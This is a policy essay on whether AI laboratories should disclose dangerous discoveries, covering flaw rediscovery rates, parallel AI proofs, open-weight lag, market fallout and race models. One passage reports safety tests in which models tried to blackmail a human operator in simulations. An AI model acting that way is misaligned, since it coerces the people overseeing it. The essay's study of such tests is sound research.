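Before AI models could find flaws in large numbers, researchers tried to measure how often different people found the same ones. Their results describe that period and are not a forecast, but they show that the rate depends heavily on what researchers count.

Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, obtained records from a group that wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The records covered more than 200 exploits between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the group was still keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years.

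The study also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant rate of discovery. That implies an r of about 0.145, more than double 0.057. The 0.057 figure is the median across calendar years, so the years when many flaws came to light have little effect on it. The 0.145 figure comes from following 127 exploits from the day the group found them. It suits the disclosure rule better because the rule also assumes a constant rate, and it raises the threshold from 13% to about 30%.

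The table applies both figures and the hypothetical six-month median to a repair that takes half a year with a warning and three years without one.

| Assumed speed of rediscovery | Telling lowers the risk if the leak chance is below | Average exposure if silent | Exposure if told and leaked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of six months | 97% | 27 months | 6 months |
| Mean of 6.9 years | 30% | 7 months | 6 months |
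| 5.7% a year | 13% | 3 months | 6 months |

Staying silent results in fewer months of exposure only in the bottom row, and only if the chance of a leak is above roughly 48%.

Both RAND figures count only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy about flaws are most concerned with a slightly different question. A spy agency that found one of the group's flaws would have kept quiet, and the data would still list the flaw as undiscovered. But many of the outsiders who published were presumably defenders, so the rate for adversaries alone could be higher or lower than either figure.

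*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Two or more parties had independently found 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

Those are the revised figures from October 2017. In July, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* had reported a rate of 15 to 20% within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) then acknowledged that many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the NSA's own collection of flaws.

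The 12.7% can't be used directly in the disclosure rule because it is a share of all flaws, not a yearly rate. It probably also understates how often others would find a flaw that nobody repaired, since people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

The timing of rediscoveries is more useful for thinking about AI. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until Google and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other. A constant rate of rediscovery can't account for this clustering. Perhaps researchers had begun to use similar tools or examine the same code, making a flaw that had survived for years easy for several people to find at about the same time. A laboratory that has just found an old flaw with a new model should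 worry that others will soon find it too.

### Parallel discovery by AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have already produced the same mathematical results at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026, both published proofs that VP and VNP are different, settling an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. VNP is a large family of polynomials, and VP contains those that a computer can evaluate with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. The companies proved that some polynomials in VNP cannot be evaluated that efficiently.

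Two AI companies announced proofs that VP≠VNP about four hours apart, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps, which suggests that neither company simply copied the other.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs on the same day but may have found them at different times. OpenAI, which published second, dated its result to 6 November, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It probably released the proof when it did because Anthropic had just released its own. If OpenAI found the proof first, its head start was at most 17 days.

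A month earlier, in October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent.

Two pairs of proofs can't establish a rate. Both companies had every reason to try these famous problems, and matching announcements are more noticeable than a result that only one company has. But the encryption that protects the internet is an obvious target too. The stronger objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at the frontier, so how quickly one repeats the other's work is weak evidence of how quickly an adversary with weaker models could.

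The best available evidence for this warning time is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

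The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar gap in July, using its own tests. On 70 short tasks, some involving cryptography, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

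These estimates indicate roughly when outsiders could begin a search, but succeeding would probably take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI found the withheld weaknesses with unreleased models, so outsiders start further behind than a comparison of released models suggests. Outsiders also have to choose the right problem and pay for the computing. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. But a government that has its own stronger model, or can steal one, doesn't have to wait for a model the public can download.

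An adversary's chance of rediscovery is therefore probably low at first and much higher once it can get a capable model. That favours telling defenders immediately when they can finish a repair within the lag. A browser company can often do that, but for most users of RSA, seven months or even two years is only enough time to begin the migration.

Open-weight models also make fixing a flaw more dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, develops the browser in public, so a fix can be visible before users have it. The disclosure rule accounts only for leaks that happen when a flaw is disclosed, but the adversary would learn of the flaw from the fix even if everyone kept the secret.

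### When there is nothing to repair

Suppose a model works out how to make an influenza virus spread more easily. Human bodies can't be sent an update the way software can. If no defence exists, telling people doesn't speed up a repair. S − D and the threshold are then both zero, so any chance of a leak makes telling people more dangerous than staying silent. This holds however quickly an adversary would find the method, because r is multiplied by zero.

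The argument is easy to misuse in biology, where others may well find the same thing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks it was set. Even if others will find the same thing, that doesn't justify telling people who can't do anything about it.

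Someone can usually act on a warning. A company that makes DNA to order could refuse orders for the dangerous sequence, though it would have to know what to look for. Vaccine developers could start work, but they would also need some of the details. A hospital could stock more masks and ventilators knowing only that the risk had risen. The lab needs to estimate separately for each group how much time a warning would save and how likely it is to leak, and it may decide to tell only the DNA company.

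Encryption cannot be fully repaired either, because a fix does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. If the owners of those messages learn of the weakness in time, they can still limit the damage by changing any passwords the messages contained or moving an informant identified in them.

### Whether to keep looking

A laboratory can also avoid deciding whether to disclose flaws by not looking for them. This option came into dispute in late 2026, when the US government reportedly asked laboratories to pause work on breaking encryption.

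Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to understand a weakness and respond. She opposes slowing discovery itself, because researchers gain confidence in an encryption method by trying for years to break it and failing. A method that nobody has tried to break may only look strong. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by legitimate researchers would leave adversaries free to continue.

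Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses. Many others also oppose restrictions. Geller (2026) reported on 7 December, in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that major companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security.

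The case for stopping is that no one can steal an attack a laboratory never developed. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. An unfinished attack also can't leak through a briefing or an angry employee. This is a serious argument if the adversary is patient and has good spies but weak mathematicians.

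Mowshowitz grants the point but thinks the pause protects less than it seems to. The laboratories had put far more effort into their models in general than into breaking encryption. A thief who stole a model's weights could use the model to work on encryption without needing the laboratory's results. Progress elsewhere continues during the pause, and each new general-purpose model makes the eventual search easier.

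The safe length of a pause depends on how far behind the adversary is. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve, and thinks halting work at the three leading laboratories would gain between a few months and a year or two. After the first six months, he writes, defenders would have to worry that a break could come at any time, without knowing which methods it would affect. It would be harder to persuade companies to pay to replace their encryption when nobody could say what was wrong with it. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of continuing were bad enough.

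The disclosure rule can also help a laboratory decide whether to search for a flaw. Searching and telling defenders is safer than never searching if the combined chance of theft and a leak is below 1 − exp(−r(S − D)). If the laboratory searches but tells nobody, defenders are worse off than if it had never searched, because it has added the risk of theft without giving anyone more warning time. The case for continuing the research therefore depends on somebody using the results for defence.

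The value of finding a flaw also depends on which encryption it affects. The NSA and NIST have already told organisations to replace the older methods quickly, so one more weakness in RSA might not speed up many migrations. A flaw in the new standards would be much more useful to defenders now, before the whole world has adopted them. That suggests pausing attacks on old encryption while continuing to test its replacements. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, in a podcast interview that Mowshowitz quotes, said that making new algorithms resistant means looking for attacks on them, and that many of those attacks would probably work on older algorithms too. If he is right, a laboratory that thoroughly tests the replacements also risks discovering new ways to break the encryption that people still use.

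## The economic argument: losses, markets and jobs beyond the laboratory

Months of exposure matter because people lose money or secrets in that time, and the laboratory is seldom among them. If criminals exploit a flaw in a payment network, the banks, shops and customers who use it bear most of the losses. Other economic reasons for disclosure apply even when a breakthrough endangers nobody. A laboratory with knowledge that will move prices has an unfair advantage over anyone it trades with. A useful method is worth more when thousands of companies can use it. And governments may need time to prepare for a model that can do many people's jobs.

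### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in software that most of a country's banks use to process payments. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that criminals will exploit the flaw and cause $5 billion of losses. If it warns the banks, the chance falls to 4%, which reduces expected losses by $300 million. The warning costs the laboratory $20 million in researchers' time and delayed products, and the repairs cost the banks $100 million. The laboratory would bear 1% of any losses, because some of its customers could not pay their bills.

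| | Cost of the warning | Expected losses avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $20 million | $3 million | −$17 million |
| Banks, shops and customers | $100 million | $297 million | +$197 million |
| Everyone together | $120 million | $300 million | +$180 million |

A laboratory that cared only about profit would say nothing, even though a warning would leave the country $180 million better off. It would have a financial reason to warn others only if it bore more than a fifteenth of the losses itself. Economists call this kind of harm, which a company can ignore because other people pay for it, an externality.

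The example assumes that the flaw is real. If the banks can't tell whether it is and spend the $100 million anyway, the warning is worth giving only when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 40%. That is a reason to verify a finding before sharing it, if the check is quick.

Real laboratories have other motives, such as protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits and new regulation, and Anthropic and OpenAI did report their encryption findings. Announcing an alarming finding also advertises the model behind it. A laboratory may therefore have plenty of reason to announce a problem but too little to spend months helping small banks fix it.

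### The Bank of England's warning

Banks face the same problem. A bank that puts off replacing its encryption saves money, but if thieves get in, customers of other banks may lose confidence too. Financial regulators exist partly to deal with losses that spread this way.

In May 2026, weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the Bank of England and other UK authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI. In July the Bank told financial firms to act on it, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) concluded from the July report that banks might have less time to fix a flaw before somebody used it. A regulator can act on that information without knowing about any specific flaw.

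In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Bank of England for the first time asked financial firms to prioritise replacing the encryption algorithms that protect their systems, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *英国央行拟下调银行资本要求 并警示AI热潮背后的债务风险* (2026). The passage 财联社 quotes concerns a long-term danger from quantum computers, while Basu and Sabin describe the Bank as also worried about advances in AI.

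Six days later, on the day of the NSA's warning, the tone was more urgent. Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption. The existing migration deadlines did not change, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). But two people told Reuters that the Bank had instructed lenders at a meeting that Wednesday to move faster, according to The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026). The official target for critical systems was still 2031.

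中财网's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that upgrading to post-quantum encryption will cost UK banks between $625 million and $1.2 billion, and banks worldwide up to $25 billion. It also reports that HSBC told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year on cyber defence. The banks would have had to pay for most of the migration anyway, so the cost of a warning is the extra expense of doing the work sooner, plus the value of the other work those staff would have done. If haste added a fifth to the worldwide bill, or $5 billion, removing a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss would cover that extra expense.

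### The market reaction in December 2026

Bitcoin's price is the clearest record of how investors responded to the encryption news. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could derive a private key from its public key could spend the owner's coins. The prices below come from Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026), MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), which use slightly different data.

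| Date | News | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November | Rumours of hidden findings | About $59,200 |
| 1 December | The day after Anthropic's lattice papers | Peak of $61,243 |
| 3 December | The morning after the NSA's warning | Close to $52,000 at one point |
| 5 December, early | Before the joint statement | Low of $43,303, or about $41,400 on CoinDesk's figures |
| 5 December, later | After the joint statement | About $44,600 |

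Bitcoin rose slightly while rumours spread, then fell after the government confirmed there was something to worry about without saying what. Cryptocurrencies together lost $203 billion in the 24 hours to Saturday morning and more than $420 billion in a week.

Many investors had borrowed to buy bitcoin, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much they had learned about encryption. Someone who puts up $10,000 and borrows $40,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops by 20%. Lenders force a sale before that point, which pushes the price down and triggers more forced sales. Bitcoin fell about 10% in half an hour on Friday evening, and Berkowitz reports that more than 500,000 traders had their positions closed in the sell-off.

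By contrast, shares in security companies rose before US markets opened on 3 December, with Cloudflare up 11%, Palo Alto Networks 10% and CrowdStrike 8.5%. IonQ and D-Wave, which make quantum computers, each rose about 10%, although exploiting the weakness that The New York Times' sources described does not require a quantum computer. Investors seem to have been guessing at what the laboratories had found.

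Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, blames the rout on panic about encryption and says bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September. But a fall that large implies a September price of at least $74,000, so more than two-fifths of the decline came before December. US technology shares had also been falling for weeks.

The $203 billion fall in bitcoin's value did not destroy that much wealth. If the danger is real, bitcoin was too expensive before the warning, and the warning spared later buyers a loss. Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins, worth some $89 billion at the rebound price, are in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. He thinks the problem can be solved, but no company can order all of bitcoin's users to upgrade. The bank cut its year-end price forecast from $100,000 to $60,000. The way the news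 came out more plausibly harmed people who had to sell in a panic at $42,000 and would have held on if they had known more.

Sabin puts much of the blame on the lack of detail. In a post he later deleted, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Sabin fears that people will be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is as serious as it sounds. Flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had caused a similar scare in October, but they proved much harder to exploit than the early warnings suggested. "Imagine doing this about, say, a natural disaster," Zack Korman, who runs a security start-up, told Sabin.

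This is good evidence against vague public alarms, but it doesn't show that markets would have been calmer after a full account. Naming elliptic curves as the weak point might have pushed bitcoin's price down further, with good reason, but it would probably have spared some unrelated assets.

### Trading on a secret

A laboratory that had known all this in October could have sold bitcoin short (bet on a fall in its price) and bought shares in security companies. None of the news reports alleges that anyone with advance knowledge did so, but it is not obvious that the law would have prevented such trades.

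US law does not generally require both sides of a trade to have the same information. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting and bought their shares. He had no duty to tell the sellers what he knew. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court held that trading on confidential information is fraud when the trader deceives its source.

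A laboratory employee who secretly trades on the laboratory's findings is likely to be breaking the law. So is an official who trades on a finding learned at work, or a company that promises secrecy in return for a briefing and then buys shares. But a laboratory that trades on its own research has usually deceived nobody. Similarly, an investor who works out that a company's accounts are false may legally bet against it. US regulators treat Bitcoin as a commodity, and the rules against fraud in commodity markets resemble those for shares, but courts have tested them less. European rules reach further, and since the end of 2024 the EU has banned insider dealing in crypto assets too.

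Security researchers have already sought to profit from a flaw through the stock market. In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, before telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares, and MedSec was to receive part of the profit. When Muddy Waters published a report on the weaknesses, the shares fell about 5% that day. US regulators later confirmed that some of the devices' equipment was vulnerable.

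The economist Jack Hirshleifer described an incentive to publish discoveries in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). An inventor who can't patent an idea can still buy assets the idea will make more valuable, and then publish it. The trading profits can fund discovery and encourage publication. But an AI laboratory could earn just as much by announcing an attack as by announcing a cure.

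Besides encryption, a laboratory might hold market-moving news about the cost of training AI. In January 2025 Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, by its own account, had cost little to train. Lenders now have more at stake. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A laboratory that learned to train models with a tenth of the computing power would have important evidence about whether data centre owners could repay their debts.

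Still, the unfair advantage is a weak reason for disclosure, because a laboratory can remove most of it by forbidding itself and its staff to trade. Private briefings make the problem worse, because more people could then trade on the news. They can also favour one country's companies. All eight companies that endorsed the NSA's guidance are American, and a security company that hears early can prepare its products before a foreign rival knows there is a market for them. Only a public announcement gives everybody the news at the same time, but that may be the worst option for a dangerous finding.

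### Knowledge that many people can use

Unlike a lorry, a route-planning algorithm can serve any number of hauliers at once. If it would save each of 1,000 companies $100,000 a year, sharing one company's secret algorithm with the rest would raise total savings from $100,000 to $100 million a year. A company that kept the algorithm secret might earn more than it saved by undercutting its competitors, but much of that gain would be profit they lost.

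Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that existing knowledge is most useful when everyone has free access to it, because using it again costs society nothing. But he also argued that companies have little reason to pay for research if they must give their discoveries away. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea until they've seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

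AI companies have a way around Arrow's problem. A laboratory can run the routing algorithm on its own computers, charge hauliers to submit their deliveries and send back the routes. The hauliers get most of the savings and never see the method. Through this kind of secrecy, society mainly loses the chance for outsiders to check the method, improve it or apply it to something its owner hadn't thought of.

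OpenAI made its mathematical results of autumn 2026 available to everyone. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) lists the results on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Multiplying matrices takes up much of an AI model's computing time, so a faster method sounds extremely valuable. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that multiplying two n-by-n matrices now takes about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37 with the best earlier method.

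Like Anthropic's lattice algorithm, though, the new method may be faster only at sizes nobody uses. Ordinary software mostly uses methods that take about n^3 steps, because the theoretically faster ones have enormous overheads. If each step of OpenAI's method involved a million extra steps of work, it would match the speed of ordinary software only when n reached 100 million. Storing one matrix of that size would take 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per number.

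Publication was still useful because outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and one of them may yet find a version with a small overhead. This is the sort of work Nelson thought companies would neglect. But OpenAI gave up little revenue by publishing a method with no demonstrated practical use, and it gained considerable prestige. Its decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory would give away a training method that halved its costs.

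A reasonable compromise for harmless results is for the laboratory to profit from a discovery for a while, then publish it. How long depends on what the research cost. If the routing algorithm cost $5 million to find and earns its owner $10 million a year, the laboratory recovers that cost in six months, though it also has to cover the cost of searches that found nothing.

### Notice of effects on jobs

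The US WARN Act generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. It doesn't require an AI laboratory to give notice when its new model makes layoffs possible at thousands of other companies.

Laboratories publish some relevant evidence. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by occupational task, showing how people use models already on sale. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the results with human work. It is closer to an early warning, because a laboratory could run the same test on an unreleased model and give a labour ministry the scores. Neither source shows how many jobs will be lost, or when, since that depends on what employers do.

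Telling governments privately about a model a few months before its release may not help them much. If a ministry needs 18 months to redesign its training courses and hears about a model three months before launch, the notice makes a difference only if employers take between 15 and 18 months to adopt the model. If they adopt it sooner, the new courses will be late even with the notice, and if they take longer, the ministry can start at launch and still finish in time. Regular test scores, published as models improve, would help governments plan more than advance word of a particular launch. Laboratories could publish these scores without revealing how they train their models.

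Early warnings about jobs can also be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists. If students and hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse. An employer who hears that a model will soon be able to do junior accountants' work may stop hiring before anyone has shown that it can. Laboratories also have a financial interest in such claims, since they sell the models to those employers. Ministries therefore have good reason to ask for the full test results and to have someone outside the laboratory repeat the tests.

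### Sharing the profits instead

Some proposals would let laboratories keep their breakthroughs secret but have them share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative scheme, a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

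In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would pay $9 billion on its profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and $200 billion on the second trillion. A company with profits of $90 billion, huge by today's standards, would pay nothing. A company gives up little by making the promise while such profits are remote, which is why the proposal is for companies to commit early.

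A windfall clause addresses the complaint that a few shareholders would collect most of the gains from a discovery, while keeping much of the reward for making one. It doesn't help a bank with a flaw in its payment software. Displaced workers might also wait years for help, because a model can put many people out of work long before its developer earns 0.1% of world output.

The promise also has to last until the money arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of them.

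## The argument for telling rival laboratories, and the risk of a faster race

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulations where they had the opportunity and a strong incentive to blackmail a human operator. Every model tried it at least some of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Laboratories train their models in similar ways, so a fault one finds may well turn up in the others' models. Dangerous abilities may also appear in rivals' models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the same mathematical results within weeks of each other. A rival that hears of a danger can look for it before releasing its next model.

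Sharing a fix also takes much less work than finding it again. If six laboratories each spend four months learning to block the same attack, they do two years of work in total, and the slowest laboratory's customers are exposed for longest. A laboratory that shares its fix gives up a selling point, but it makes an accident with a rival's model less likely, and such an accident could bring strict new rules for the whole industry.

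Laboratories may also take fewer risks if they know how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. A laboratory that overestimates its competitors might skip safety tests out of a similar fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research, so fear and secrecy could increase each other.

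But a laboratory might instead learn that a rival is only weeks behind, and hurry.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a late race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

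Assisting a rival would presumably mean giving it OpenAI's breakthroughs. But the clause leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement, including whether the rival is careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI would also need to know how far the rival has got, so a laboratory that hid its progress would be unlikely to receive help.

On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman published a new set of OpenAI principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as more personal and more political than the company's Charter. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor, because the new principles did not repeat its promise to do so. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". His proposed solution, to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring, differs from helping one careful leader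 to finish first.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise. But a competitor would be unwise to rely on a commitment that the company left out of its latest principles.

### Racing to the precipice

The main objection to telling rivals where they stand comes from a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

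- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

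The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team gains only 1 point by dropping all its precautions, while capabilities can differ by up to 10 points. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully cautious leader by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

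The table gives the results for all three states of knowledge, where x is the winner's capability, Δ is the gap between the best two teams, and k = en − e + 1. No safety level can go above 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
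| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) to this |

In one example, two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, with µ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1.

If neither team knows anything, both choose complete safety. A wins by 0.5 to 0.3, and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65, so A wins and the chance of disaster is 25%.

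If A and B can see each other's capabilities, both cut their safety. If A kept its safety at 0.75, its score would also be 0.75, and B could beat it by cutting its own safety below 0.55. B would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it and even a dangerous win is worth something. A can see this coming and cuts its safety too, which makes B cut further. B can cut no further when its safety reaches 0 and its score is 1.3. A has to lower its safety to 0.2 to match that score. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

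The same knowledge helps if B is far behind. Suppose B's capability is only 0.3. Without knowing this, A still chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If A knows, it can choose complete safety, because B would lose even if it took no precautions.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. The danger of close races outweighs the safety of lopsided ones because a 1-point lead is enough to make the winner completely safe, and a larger lead can't reduce the risk further. When µ is 1 or less, no team can lead by more than 1 point, and the two averages are identical at maximum enmity.

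Lower enmity can reverse the result, as these figures for two teams show.

| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the bottom row, telling every team where it stands makes a disaster less likely. A team that doesn't much mind losing will accept losing safely once it knows it is behind. If it doesn't know, it may take risks to beat a rival that was already ahead.

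The paper is best known for its conclusion that information increases danger, and in its model total ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Laboratories now know a good deal about their own progress and can't return to that state, but they can decide whether to tell their rivals. Telling them means moving from the fourth column of the table to the fifth, which can raise or lower the risk.

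Enmity is easier to change than µ. Halving enmity cuts the risk in every column of the table, except where the risk is already zero. A laboratory with a share in its rivals' profits would have less to lose by coming second, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the racing model to study a pledge to share profits.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still make the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues added this to a two-sided version of the model, with states as the competitors. If the two scores are a and b, the first state wins with probability

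exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a smaller advantage, so both sides take more care. The effect is strongest in close races where each side can see the other's capabilities, which are the most dangerous races in the original model. In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6, and more dangerous when m was higher. They conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development, when success is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end.

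They illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. But secrecy did harm in the intercontinental missile race, they argue, because the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response.

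The missile case is less convincing than it looks, because most of the American build-up came after the United States knew it was ahead. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Fear of being behind doesn't easily explain that growth.

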